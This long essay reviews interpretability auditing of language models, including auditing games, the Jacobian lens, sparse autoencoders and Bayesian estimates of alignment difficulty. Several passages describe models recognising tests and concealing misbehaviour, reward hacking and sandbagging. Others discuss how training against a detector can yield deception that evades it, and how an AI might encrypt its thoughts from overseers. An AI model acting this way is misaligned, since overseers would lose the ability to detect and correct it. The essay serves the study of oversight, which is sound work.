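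After the game, when the answers were known, the two teams worked together on sparse autoencoders and other tools that the blue team had not used. Some looked promising, but this is weak evidence that they would have changed the result, because a signal is much easier to find when you know which models have it.

### Released models, where nobody has the answer

When developers audit a model they plan to release, no red team can tell them afterwards whether their findings were right. Some laboratories publish these findings in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) write in *Would This Change Your Answer?* that Anthropic frequently uses interpretability tools for its system cards. They quote two typical findings: that a model regarded getting around its permissions as a legitimate strategy, and that a model knew its clean-up code was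 concealing misbehaviour.

The most detailed recent work on such readings is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026. They introduced the Jacobian lens, which turns the activations in the middle of a language model into a short list of words that the model is disposed to say, either now or later. Let h be the activations at layer ℓ. The researchers measured how a small change in h alters the activations of the last layer, at the same point in the text and at all later points, and averaged this effect over a thousand prompts. The average is a matrix J_ℓ, and

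lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h))

where W_U is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its last layer into a score for every word. The norm step rescales the activations, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because of the averaging, the list shows words that the model would tend to say across many contexts, including some that it never says in the present one.

When used for auditing, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" in safety tests, even where the model's written answer contained no such reasoning. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to cater to the biases of the systems that scored its answers, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model disposed to write malicious code. These last two results suggest that the lens can point an auditor toward a model's flaws, but two successes on models already known to be flawed don't give a detection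 rate.

A different result matters more for how much risk a developer should report. In some tests the lens showed "fake" or "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the test. When the researchers removed these representations, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies that it had concealed. Interpretability showed that a reassuring test result was weaker evidence of safety than it looked, though it did not find a flaw by itself. A developer who finds this should raise the estimated risk.

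The experiment is also better evidence than a list of words alone, because the researchers changed the model and observed the effect. But removing part of a model's internal state can damage it. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions over a wide band of layers, accuracy on questions that need several steps of reasoning fell almost to zero. A model in that state might behave badly because its reasoning is impaired. Researchers can rule this out by checking that random changes of the same size don't have the same effect. The team did so in its experiments on how models describe experience, and the random changes made little difference.

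Finding no sign of a problem with the lens is weaker evidence than finding one. The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and its output in roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise. The lens directions account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. The lens could therefore miss a plan to deceive if the model represented it elsewhere or in terms that have no single word.

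Readings can also lower the stated risk, and these call for more caution. One such reading found that a model regarded getting around its permissions as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only because it suggests that the model would have respected the permissions if it had thought getting around them was illegitimate. That is a causal claim, and a description of the model's internal state does not establish it. To test it, researchers would have to change the prompt or the activations so that the model no longer saw its action as legitimate, and see whether it still went ahead. Such a change is often hard to make without altering something else.

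Most case studies in system cards also don't compare the interpretability tools' findings with those of someone who only reads the transcript. Without that comparison, readers can't tell how much, if anything, the tools revealed beyond what anyone could see in the model's written reasoning.

### Flaws that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues made that comparison for behaviours that arose on their own. They ran each ordinary prompt through a language model 30 times and had another model look for anything unexpected in the answers. For each oddity, an agent then made 5 to 15 changes to the prompt and measured whether the behaviour became more or less common. In one case the model made a mistake in a random-number function, apparently because its parameter names were misleading. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the mistake, and anyone can check this by running the new prompt.

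The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the transcript, the odd behaviour and one proposed change, and asked how likely the change was to affect the behaviour. Some versions of this predictor could also consult the target model's activations five times, using a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a tool that translates activations into sentences. None did better than the version that only read the transcript. The result held for two target models and three families of predictor, despite several attempts to make the tools more useful.

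The tools sometimes helped. For the random-number mistake, one of them described the model as about to generate a whole number between the minimum and the maximum, which pointed to the misleading names. But other outputs misled the predictor or missed the point, so the tools gave no overall benefit. They usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which the predictor could already see, but almost never described how the prompt caused the behaviour.

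Karvonen and colleagues had chosen these three tools because each had helped in earlier auditing games on models with planted behaviours. The study suggests that success on planted flaws may not carry over to unplanted ones, but the task also changed. In an auditing game the auditor has to find the flaw, whereas here the predictor could already see the behaviour and had to explain it. Most of the behaviours were also simple, such as coding mistakes, while system cards cover things like writing code to fool a grader. Separating these explanations would require setting the same prediction task for planted and unplanted behaviours and comparing the results.

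*AuditBench* contains more direct evidence that planted flaws are a poor guide. All its training recipes used the same 14 behaviours, yet the average success rate across tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest recipe to 22.2% on the hardest. The measured rate therefore depends heavily on how the researchers planted and hid the flaw. Text completion with generated prompts reached 86.6% on one group of models trained on documents, probably because continuing a document resembles the training that planted the behaviour. Auditors cannot exploit a training recipe in this way when a flaw arises by itself.

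Other differences tend to make planted flaws harder to find than real ones. Red teams train their models to resist discovery, whereas most ordinary flaws involve no concealment, and it was for ordinary flaws that Hubinger promised a mulligan, or second chance, in the 2019 post. Taylor and colleagues add that they trained sandbagging directly into their models, which left the blue team no written reasoning about it to read. A model that worked out for itself that it should underperform might reveal this in its reasoning, although it might also adapt to the auditors' methods. On the other side, Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow extra training changes only a small and readable part of a model's representations, which would make planted flaws unusually easy to detect by examining the model's internals. It is therefore unclear whether the published detection rates are too high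 or too low for real flaws, and the answer may well differ between careless and deceptive flaws.

Audits do find behaviours that nobody planted. The agent that holds hundreds of conversations in parallel found that Claude Opus 4 very often began to express spiritual bliss after talking to another copy of itself for long enough. Anthropic reported this in the system card. The agent found the behaviour by talking to the model, without examining its internals. This finding can't be used to calculate a detection rate because nobody knows how many other behaviours the agent missed.

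Two separate audits can give an estimate of how many flaws both missed, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching fish twice and counting how many they caught both times. If one audit finds 10 flaws, the other finds 8 and they share 4, the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20, so both missed 6. The estimate assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, and *AuditBench* suggests otherwise. Using ordinary chat, the agent found the concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits but the habit of deferring to users who are wrong in only 17. Using Petri's transcripts, it found them in 37 and 41 respectively. Both audits would miss a flaw that is hard for every method to find, and the estimate would then be too low.

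## When a reading of the network cannot be trusted

Auditing games measure how often people and AI agents find flaws in current models. Those rates may not carry over to a model that is much larger, relies on concepts people don't have, or has learned to make its internals look harmless. Olah and other researchers had raised all three worries by 2021, and later experiments have tested some of them.

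### From 50,000 parameters to hundreds of billions

Olah worried most about the size of networks, because the largest language models of 2021 were at least two million times bigger than any circuit he considered carefully understood. He told 80,000 Hours that part of the answer was motifs, patterns that recur throughout a network. The term comes from systems biology, where Uri Alon and others had used motifs to make sense of biological networks. Some motifs, such as the union of two cases in the dog-head circuit, don't save much work, but equivariance simplified the curve circuits 50-fold.

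Closing a gap of a factor of two million would take almost four savings of that size, multiplied together. It is hard to see how a language model would allow that many, because words don't come in rotated copies as curves do. Olah himself said that extending the existing circuits approach was not what he would bet on most.

He had more hope for larger structures. His team had seen clusters of neurons with very similar jobs, and parts of networks where all the weights followed one systematic pattern, which reminded him of tissue in biology. Researchers might study a large model at this scale and examine circuits only where something looked important for safety. Circuits would then be a foundation for checking disputed claims, like axioms in mathematics. But an auditor who used the larger structures to decide which circuits to skip would be trusting that view for the parts nobody had checked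 in detail.

Olah imagined a thousand paid auditors, and Wiblin asked why there couldn't be 100,000 if these networks came to make up a large part of the economy. If an auditor needs an hour for each concept, a thousand people working 2,000 hours a year would cover two million concepts a year. If even a small model contains a billion concepts, as Amodei guesses, a thousand auditors would need 500 years to read it, and 100,000 would need five. On these figures, people can't read a whole model before its release without a great deal of automation, which Olah regarded as a fallback.

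The alignment researcher Paul Christiano was less worried about size. In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021), his response to Open Philanthropy's request for proposals, he argued that researchers almost never had a good understanding of anything in a network, large or small, so the problem was not yet that good methods scaled badly. He thought there was a very good chance that once people could reliably explain small pieces, computers could repeat the same steps efficiently enough for the largest models.

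An experiment in *Curve Circuits* gave Christiano an idea of how much work remained on small pieces of the network. Setting the activations of the curve neurons to zero reduced the network's accuracy by 3.3%, and replacing those neurons with hand-written curve detectors recovered half of the lost accuracy. Christiano found this the most exciting part of the circuits work because it came close to testing an explanation by using it in place of the neurons it explained. But the sample was small enough that the result might be noise. Zeroing a neuron may also do unusual damage, in which case even a crude imitation could recover half of the lost accuracy. He suggested that a newcomer to the field finish the work on curve detectors before trying anything else.

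Sceptics often told Olah that vision models were a special case and that his approach would fail on models that plan, use language or are very large. He called this a reasonable concern when it came up in the comments on Hubinger's 2019 post. He also pointed out that in 2013, as far as he knew, nobody had expected this much progress on vision models, and many people had thought it impossible to really understand them. That is a fair reason not to dismiss the progress once it has been made, but it doesn't show that the approach will work on those other models.

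### Pulling mixed neurons apart

Amodei recounts that after the move to Anthropic, the researchers found some individual neurons in language models that they could interpret immediately, but the vast majority responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. The cause was superposition, which delayed the work for a while. The main tool for undoing it is the sparse autoencoder, which Anthropic and others adapted from signal processing.

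Let x stand for the n activations of a layer. In the basic design, a sparse autoencoder turns x into m feature values, where m is usually much larger than n, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

f = ReLU(W_e · x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d · f + b_d

Training adjusts the matrices W_e and W_d and the constants b_e and b_d so as to make

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ_i f_i

as small as possible on average over many inputs. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second puts a price on every active feature, so the autoencoder learns to describe each x with only a few of them. A larger λ gives shorter descriptions and a worse reconstruction. Each column of W_d is a direction in the layer's activations, and researchers work out what it stands for from the texts that activate the corresponding feature.

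Many of these features are far more specific than neurons. Amodei's examples include one for hedging or hesitating, literally or figuratively, and one for genres of music that express discontent. Anthropic had an AI system label the features, since nobody could go through 30 million by hand. The features also affect behaviour, and when researchers amplified the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Researchers have also traced some circuits between features. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model activates a feature for Texas and then one for Austin.

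These results persuaded Amodei to bet strongly, in 2025, that interpretability would reliably diagnose problems in very advanced AI within five to ten years. But anyone who reads only an autoencoder's features cannot see what it fails to reconstruct. Suppose a dangerous feature is active on one input in a million, and the autoencoder misses it each time with a squared error of 1. This adds only 0.000001 to the average error, so training does almost nothing to make the autoencoder learn the feature. The label "rifle" for a dog together with a cat could depend on such a feature.

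At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one of the leading teams in the field, announced that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) recommends that researchers choose a concrete task related to safety, start with the simplest methods, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and develop new methods only when those fail.

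Part of the reason was the team's own experience with sparse autoencoders, on which it had spent much of 2024. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team had measured its progress by the trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active features, and had improved that trade-off without knowing how small the error had to be before anyone could rely on the features. It learned more from practical tests. For example, the team had expected a classifier built on a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar kinds of data, but it mostly did not. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. The team still found them useful for discovering unexpected things, which is what Olah most wanted audits to do.

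Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already lowered his expectations. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, he said he hoped that interpretability could identify 90% of the concepts a model uses, 90% of the time, and that other techniques would cover the rest. This hope is close to the mulligan in Olah's 2021 list of fallbacks.

An interpretability researcher at OpenAI replied in December 2025 with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal defence of the original goal. In 2022 researchers had explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads. Each head had 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500, and the circuit left out the layers of ordinary neurons. The OpenAI team could now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person could often fully understand the resulting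 circuit in a day.

The comparison somewhat favors the newer work, because the team trained new models to have sparse circuits, whereas the 2022 researchers had to work with an existing model. The essay acknowledges this and guesses that the technique will extend to existing models. It also acknowledges that every current method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests of understanding that researchers can think of. It considers a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a language model from 2018, to be a plausible goal.

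One reader objected that answering even a narrow question about a model requires very broad knowledge. Anyone who says that a model is not planning something has to show that no hidden structure elsewhere undermines the answer. Also, when researchers remove a component from a network, other parts make up for it to some extent, so removing an important component can have little effect and make it look unimportant.

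In mid-2026 researchers were still arguing about sparse autoencoders, a basic tool of interpretability. The AxBench benchmark had reported that even simple methods beat them at steering language models, and a later paper reported that sparse autoencoders can outperform those methods. By June a supporter of AxBench had made a song about the dispute, *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), with one verse mocking sparse autoencoders and another mocking the rival approach.

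The pragmatic programme also has critics. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods have drawbacks that simpler methods don't, so if researchers judge both by the same practical results, the work that survives will be whatever met the target, whether or not it explained anything. It adds that tools meant to monitor a model's thoughts by translating activations into sentences can describe thoughts the model never had.

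Nobody has closed the gap that Olah described. In January 2026 a forum post introduced a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters, and its title called them "uninterpreted". Researchers can now find millions of features in a commercial model, but they can't say what a complete list would contain. A finding about one feature may be quite reliable if it is confirmed by changing the feature and watching the model's behaviour, but a claim that a model contains nothing dangerous also covers all the parts researchers haven't interpreted.

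### Would better models be easier to read?

Another reason Olah did not despair about size was that he thought models often become easier to understand as they improve. To explain this, he drew a curve, reproduced in Hubinger's post, that plots interpretability against capability without units.

Interpretability starts high, because a very simple model is easy to understand. A linear regression, for example, multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results. As models become more capable, interpretability falls into what Olah called the "Valley of Confused Abstractions", where models lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use rough approximations instead. It rises as models approach human performance and their concepts become crisp. Beyond human performance it falls again, because the concepts may still be crisp but people no longer share them.

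If the curve is right, interpretability should be most useful around when AI begins to match people, but it may not stay that useful for long. Hubinger thought the curve's final decline might disappear if AI systems helped auditors understand unfamiliar concepts.

Olah's first evidence was that he found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, an earlier and weaker image classifier. This compares only two models, and his team had spent thousands of hours on one of them. In 2021 he cited a more systematic study by Jacob Hilton and colleagues, which he thought was perhaps the most rigorous result supporting this view.

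In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton's team trained networks to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges saws and enemies to reach a coin at the end of the level. A program generates the levels at random, so the researchers could control how varied the training was. They trained two models on each of seven sets of levels, ranging in size from 100 to 100,000. Two researchers independently judged eight features from each model without being told how many levels it had trained on. They assessed whether each feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the model's estimate of success made sense. The table averages the two models' results for each set of levels and, for interpretability, the four sets of ratings.

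| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the models completed over 99% of the levels they had trained on. Models trained on few levels had memorised them, sometimes using irrelevant background objects, while models trained on many had to learn what a saw or an enemy looks like. Hilton's team proposed that interpretable features tend to form if and only if the training data are varied enough at the relevant level of abstraction.

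The ratings were rough. For a model trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other rated 8.75%. The raters could partly guess the number of levels from the smoothness of the graphs they saw, and they stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. The team therefore called the results "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

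The study also varied the training data, not the size of the model, so it supports only part of Olah's curve. Its results suggest that a model that has learned something general is easier to interpret than one that has memorised its training levels, which would help explain the curve's rise out of the valley. The results don't show what happens when a model that already generalises well becomes more capable.

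Even readable features can lead an auditor to accept an incomplete account of a model. Hilton's team edited the weights of its main model to blind it to saws. The share of levels the model lost to saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, with no measurable effect on its other abilities, which seemed to confirm that the team had found the saw detector. But when the team made the saws invisible in the game itself, the unedited model lost 32.2% of levels to them. The edit had less than half the effect of real blindness, so the model must have had other ways of detecting saws.

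A readable feature also does not reveal a model's goal. The model's estimate of success rose when a coin, or something it detected as a coin, appeared, but this did not show that the model was trying to get the coin. Other researchers later moved the coin to random places in the level, and agents that had always found it at the far right in training often ran past it to the far right.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports a larger test of whether scale helps. The study compared nine image models. The smallest, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), has 6.8 million parameters, and the largest has 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. For each unit, participants saw images that activated it strongly and images that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new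 images would activate it more. Guessing would be right half the time. The study collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 people about 767 units.

With real photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the latest designs were slightly harder. When the examples were artificial images from feature visualisation, people scored lower on more accurate models. The 80% figure overstates how well people understood the units, because the new pictures were the ones that activated each unit most and least. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose less extreme pictures, people's scores dropped sharply.

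This is evidence against a general rise in interpretability with scale, though it doesn't refute the curve. AlexNet was not among the nine models, so the study can't test the comparison that first persuaded Olah. It also scored single units. If larger models spread their features over more neurons, the units could become harder to read while the features became clearer. Still, the original claim came largely from inspecting neurons, so it has lost some support if it holds only under a different measure.

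Christiano had already doubted Olah's curve in 2021. The curve gives each model a single level of interpretability, but he feared that as models grow, their most interpretable parts become easier to understand while their least interpretable parts become harder. A researcher who picks out the clearest examples would then see progress, even as auditing the whole model, which depends on understanding the least interpretable parts, became harder.

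The final decline of the curve is harder to test, because testing it requires models that have learned things people don't know. When a listener raised the problem of superhuman systems, Olah told 80,000 Hours that image classifiers were already better than he was at telling dog breeds apart, and that with effort he had learned from them. He drew on a talk in which the designer Bret Victor responded to the mathematician Richard Hamming's remark that there may be thoughts our brains can't think. Victor said that people can't hear ultrasound either, but they built instruments that turn it into something they can see.

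Olah conceded that a system's thoughts might at some point become too alien to understand, but he thought that understanding systems at or somewhat above the human level would be a big gain for safety. The chess study with AlphaZero gives him some support, though most of its candidate concepts could not be taught even to another version of the program. An oscilloscope displays a signal whose physics people already understand, whereas nobody has an independent account of an alien concept to check the display against.

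### Training against the instrument

The third use on Olah's 2019 list, feedback on process, goes beyond studying the model and makes interpretability part of training. Developers reward or penalise what they see of the model's reasoning. In his post, Hubinger described this as a way to steer training away from models that nobody can interpret, but he also warned that the model might come to look transparent without being so.

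A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose a detector gives each model a score D for how deceptive its activations look, and developers train the model to minimise

L = L_task + λ · D

where L_task measures how badly the model does its job. Suppose an honest model has a task loss of 1.0, and that deceiving the people who rate its answers would reduce this to 0.8. If the detector catches the deception, it adds a penalty of 1. The honest model then has a total loss of 1.0, a visibly deceptive one 1.8, and a deceptive one that the detector misses 0.8. Training has removed the incentive to deceive openly, but the lowest loss belongs to the model that deceives without triggering the detector. Whether training actually arrives there depends on how hard it is to reach from the model's present weights.

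Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding pessimist about AI alignment, made the general argument in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. He wrote that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts works against interpretability, because it partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly produces unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

Christiano had accepted much the same point the year before. In *Comments on OpenPhil’s Interpretability RFP*, he wrote that if developers train models not to appear to think certain thoughts, training "will find a way to hide those thoughts". He didn't know whether any interpretability technique could ever withstand such training. He was optimistic about the case where nobody trains against the detector and a model would have to hide its thinking on its own initiative. He thought this might be extremely hard, and that careful observers would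 probably see the hiding as it developed. In any case, he thought people would learn a great deal from less capable models that couldn't hide their thinking.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree less than readers might expect, because both think that training against a detector damages it. Christiano adds that developers can use interpretability without training against it, for instance to get a clear warning of an impending problem.

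Where ordinary audits fall between these cases depends on what developers do after a failure. Suppose that 10 out of 100 flawed models have, by chance, flaws that the tools can't show, and that auditors catch 70% of the other 90. The 10 pass, along with 27 of the others, so hidden flaws account for 10 of the 37 flawed models that pass, or 27%, compared with 10% before the audit. That share stays the same however often developers retrain, as long as they change nothing between attempts. But if they adjust the data after every failure and keep whatever finally passes, they are optimising against the audit by hand.

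A reader of *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* made a similar distinction, and thought it safer to use a signal to choose between training methods than to train on it directly. The reader also thought deep understanding might withstand this pressure better than a simple detector, because it lets researchers correct the cause of a problem, while a detector only identifies a symptom.

OpenAI has applied this caution to the reasoning its models write out before they answer. According to Frontier Voices, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained in October 2025 that the company leaves parts of this reasoning unsupervised so that it continues to show what the model believes. ChatGPT users see only a summary, because their reactions to the full text could influence training. Pachocki called the approach "somewhat fragile". Even without pressure from training, written reasoning is an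 incomplete record, since models can act on considerations they never write down.

Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, is the clearest recent case of interpretability dealing with something like concealment. The model misbehaved in 0% of cases on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, an unexpected improvement. It was much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations that represented this awareness and subtracted it. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) emphasised how simple the technique was and said that it had worked better than more complex ones.

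This is encouraging for Christiano's side of the argument. The model behaved differently because it recognised the test, as people fear a deceptively aligned model would, and researchers could still find that recognition inside it. A test of behaviour alone would have given a perfect score. But the 8% does not measure how the model behaves when it is not being tested. The subtraction only partly removed its awareness of the test, which would make the figure too low. Steering can also cause behaviour the model would not otherwise show, like the false confessions in *AuditBench*.

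The case also barely covers models that training pushes to hide what they represent. If developers penalised the direction that represents awareness of tests, the model might recognise tests less often, or it might represent the same recognition somewhere else. The signal along the original direction would weaken either way. To tell which had happened, the developers would need a second method that was not used in training.

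Another commenter on the OpenAI essay thought even this too hopeful and suggested that an AI might encrypt its thoughts, leaving nothing to oversee. Such a network would still need machinery in its weights to encode its plans and to use them when choosing what to do, so the hiding itself might be visible. Olah's team at OpenAI had worked on a technique that might help, called model diffing, which compares models to find which concepts have changed. Hubinger hoped to use it to follow a model through training, so that overseers could catch a change as it happened instead of searching the finished network.

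But overseers can notice such machinery only if they can read the part of the network that contains it. They can't yet do this in models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and the concealment would presumably form in a part that Christiano expected to become harder to understand. His reply therefore holds best for models small enough, or early enough in training, for people to follow what changes. For the largest models, it depends on first finding a way to read networks of that size.

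## From audit results to an estimate of how hard alignment is

If auditors can read weaker models but not the largest ones, they may still learn something about the largest from the weaker ones. Auditors who found dangerous flaws in half of the models they could read would have good reason to distrust the next one, even if they couldn't read it. Olah suggested something like this in 2021 as the last of his fallbacks, and the only one that bears on how hard alignment is in general.

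### What people expected before 2022

In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin asked Olah how interpretability might help people foresee and prevent a failure. Olah described his levels of success, from complete understanding down to the mulligan. He added that if people have some chance of catching problems as they build towards powerful systems, they also get "a sense of how common safety problems are". They might not be very confident of catching problems in the final system, but they could "help society be calibrated" about how risky such systems are.

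When a calibrated forecaster gives many events a 20% chance, about 20% of them happen. Olah's remark allows for a low estimate, which would be good news, as well as a high one. He thought that even people who expect AI to improve quickly should welcome such an estimate, unless they expect a "very, very fast take-off". The exception makes sense because people need time to train and audit several weaker systems before they can estimate how common problems are.

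Olah spent only a few sentences on this in an interview of more than two hours. He didn't explain how to get from audit results to an estimate of how hard alignment is, or talk about easy and hard worlds. In the prompt for Open Philanthropy, he set the goal of catching unanticipated problems, which applies to audits of particular models.

Paul Christiano made two remarks similar to Olah's. In a comment on Olah's prompt, he said that interpretability could provide "compelling warnings about future risks". In his longer response, *Comments on OpenPhil’s Interpretability RFP*, he expected even a partial understanding of networks to greatly clarify "open disputes about how models will generalize" and about when they may pose risks. He also expected people to learn a lot from "dumber models".

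Clarifying a dispute is closer to calibration than giving a warning is, because the result can support either side. But Christiano was writing about how and when a model becomes dangerous, and he did not propose counting how many models do.

Other researchers of the time expected evidence to change their minds about how hard alignment is, but did not link that evidence to interpretability. In a special edition of his *Alignment Newsletter*, Rohin Shah summarised four conversations AI Impacts held with researchers who thought AI safety would probably be solved by default. According to Shah, Christiano expected to change his mind mainly because of evidence from more powerful systems, such as a system that behaved well until it saw a chance to turn on people and then did so, without causing a catastrophe.

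Another of the four, the AI safety researcher Adam Gleave, said he would worry more about speculative concerns such as inner optimisers if experiments or solid theory supported them. Inner optimisers are trained networks that search for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the goal their developers trained them on. Researchers might well find one by examining a network's internals, but neither Gleave nor Christiano says so in Shah's summary.

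*Transparency and AGI safety* proposes using interpretability to settle a disagreement about when AGI will arrive. If researchers understood how GPT-3 works, they could better judge whether learning to predict text might be enough to produce AGI, or whether developers can reach it only by training a system on the right tasks in the right order. The answer would affect forecasts of when AGI arrives, but it would not show how hard AGI is to align.

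Before 2022, the leading advocate of interpretability had said that it could show how common safety problems are. None of these texts proposes using interpretability to tell whether we live in a world where alignment is easy or one where it is hard. People who credit them with that proposal are probably thinking of a later document.

### The scenarios of 2023

That document is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which set out the company's strategy. It describes a range of scenarios, from safe AI being very easy to build to it being impossible, and divides them into three groups. In optimistic scenarios, existing methods such as training on human feedback are largely sufficient. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In pessimistic ones, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so developers must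 not build one. Anthropic called finding out which scenario holds one of its top priorities.

This plan uses interpretability to work out why models behave well in tests. Suppose better training methods produce models that behave well even in very hard tests, including "honeypots" that tempt a model to misbehave when it seems able to get away with it. This could mean that alignment is very easy, or that it is extremely hard and the models have learned to play along. Anthropic wrote that telling these apart seemed "nearly impossible with other approaches, but merely very difficult with interpretability".

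The 2023 plan differs from the idea in the 2021 interview, although Olah had helped to start Anthropic. Olah imagined auditors catching some of the problems in a series of models and so learning how common such problems are. The 2023 plan requires researchers to interpret models that show no problems at all, and to do it well enough to reveal a deceptive one. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* had explicitly excluded deceptive models, so it would be wrong to attribute the 2023 plan to Olah in 2019.

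Anthropic's later tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 are a mild example of the problem the plan is meant to address, because the model's perfect score partly reflected its ability to recognise tests. Its behaviour alone would have supported the optimistic scenario more strongly than it should have.

The scenarios also measure difficulty differently from the share of training runs that go wrong. If ordinary training produced a dangerous model 60% of the time, but developers could learn to correct the cause within a few years, alignment would be hard judged by the share of failed runs but only intermediate judged by the scenarios. A count of flawed models measures how well present methods work, so it can't establish that better methods are impossible.

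Anthropic suggested that in a pessimistic scenario, the failure of safety techniques would be a key sign that the problem can't be solved. Christiano had been wary of this inference. According to Shah, Christiano thought that researchers usually either solve a cleanly stated algorithmic problem within about ten years or prove it impossible, and that early failures are little evidence of how hard it is. Shah replied that alignment is not a clean problem, because nobody can state it without intuitive words such as "trying", so he expected it to take longer. On either view, a few years of failure would not show whether the problem is impossible or just hard.

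### Counting flaws in several models

The counting that Olah hinted at requires a formula with the same three quantities as an audit of one model: the share of training runs that produce a flawed model (b), the detection rate (d) and the false-alarm rate (f). The chance that an audit raises an alarm is

a = b · d + (1 − b) · f

since auditors either catch a flawed model or flag a sound one by mistake. Write a_E for this chance in the easy world and a_H for the chance in the hard one. If n independent audits raise k alarms, the odds of the hard world against the easy one are

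(prior odds) × (a_H / a_E)^k × ((1 − a_H) / (1 − a_E))^(n − k)

For illustration, let b be 0.1 in the easy world and 0.6 in the hard one, with a 70% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate in both. An audit then raises an alarm 11.5% of the time in the easy world and 44% of the time in the hard one. The table gives the results of five audits for someone who initially considered the two worlds equally likely.

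| Alarms in five audits | Chance in the easy world | Chance in the hard world | Probability of the hard world afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 6% | 9% |
| 1 | 35% | 22% | 38% |
| 2 | 9% | 34% | 79% |
| 3 | 1% | 27% | 96% |
| 4 | 0.08% | 10% | 99% |
| 5 | 0.002% | 2% | 99.9% |

The probability of the easy world is about 91% after five clean audits, and that of the hard world is about 96% after three alarms. Audits of only five models can be this informative because the two worlds are very different, and because the calculation assumes that the audits are independent and that both error rates are known.

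Each alarm multiplies the odds of the hard world by 3.8, while each clean audit divides them by only 1.6, so one alarm cancels almost three clean audits. Alarms are stronger evidence because they are unusual in the easy world, whereas clean audits are common in both worlds. Even in the hard world, 56% of audits are clean.

The advantage disappears if auditors raise too many false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 50%, an alarm multiplies the odds of the hard world by 1.2 and a clean audit divides them by 1.3. In the main sandbagging game, the blue team flagged all three sound models in its first phase. Alarms from a team with that record would provide almost no evidence of which world we live in.

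People also need to know how many audits there were. An alarm puts the probability of the hard world at 79% if there was a single audit, but at 38% if it was the only alarm in five audits, so the same discovery can support either world. If a developer reports a flaw without mentioning the models in which auditors found nothing, readers can't tell which figure applies.

Mulligans cause the opposite problem. If developers discard every model that fails, someone who looks only at released models will see a clean record whether the developers discarded none or twenty. Outsiders would also need the results for the discarded models to estimate b.

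The final estimate also depends on the starting probability. Gleave gave a probability of about 10% that the problem is as hard as in a caricature of the view held at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in which any design not based on mathematical principles will be unsafe. That claim is more extreme than the hard world in the table, but 10% can serve as an example of an optimist's prior. Someone who starts with a 10% probability of the hard world and sees three alarms in five audits ends at 71%. Someone who starts at 90% and sees no alarms ends at 48%. Both estimates move a long way, as people would hope from evidence meant to settle a dispute.

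### Why a clean record may show little

The calculation so far assumes that auditors are equally good in both worlds. They may well be worse in the hard one, because models there could be harder to read or learn to hide what auditors look for. Suppose the detection rate in the hard world is 10% instead of 70%. An audit there then raises an alarm only 8% of the time, less often than in the easy world. After five clean audits, the probability that we are in the easy world is now about 45%, so these clean results are slight evidence for the hard world.

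When the detection rate is below about 16%, audits raise fewer alarms in the hard world than in the easy world, even though six times as many models have flaws in the hard world.

Some pessimists would expect to see good results even if alignment is hard. As Shah describes the disagreement, machine learning researchers expect to try many things until something works, while MIRI expects trial and error to produce only solutions that appear to work. A pessimist who starts out 90% confident that alignment is hard, and expects a 10% detection rate if it is, is at 92% after five clean audits. Anthropic similarly conceded that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist.

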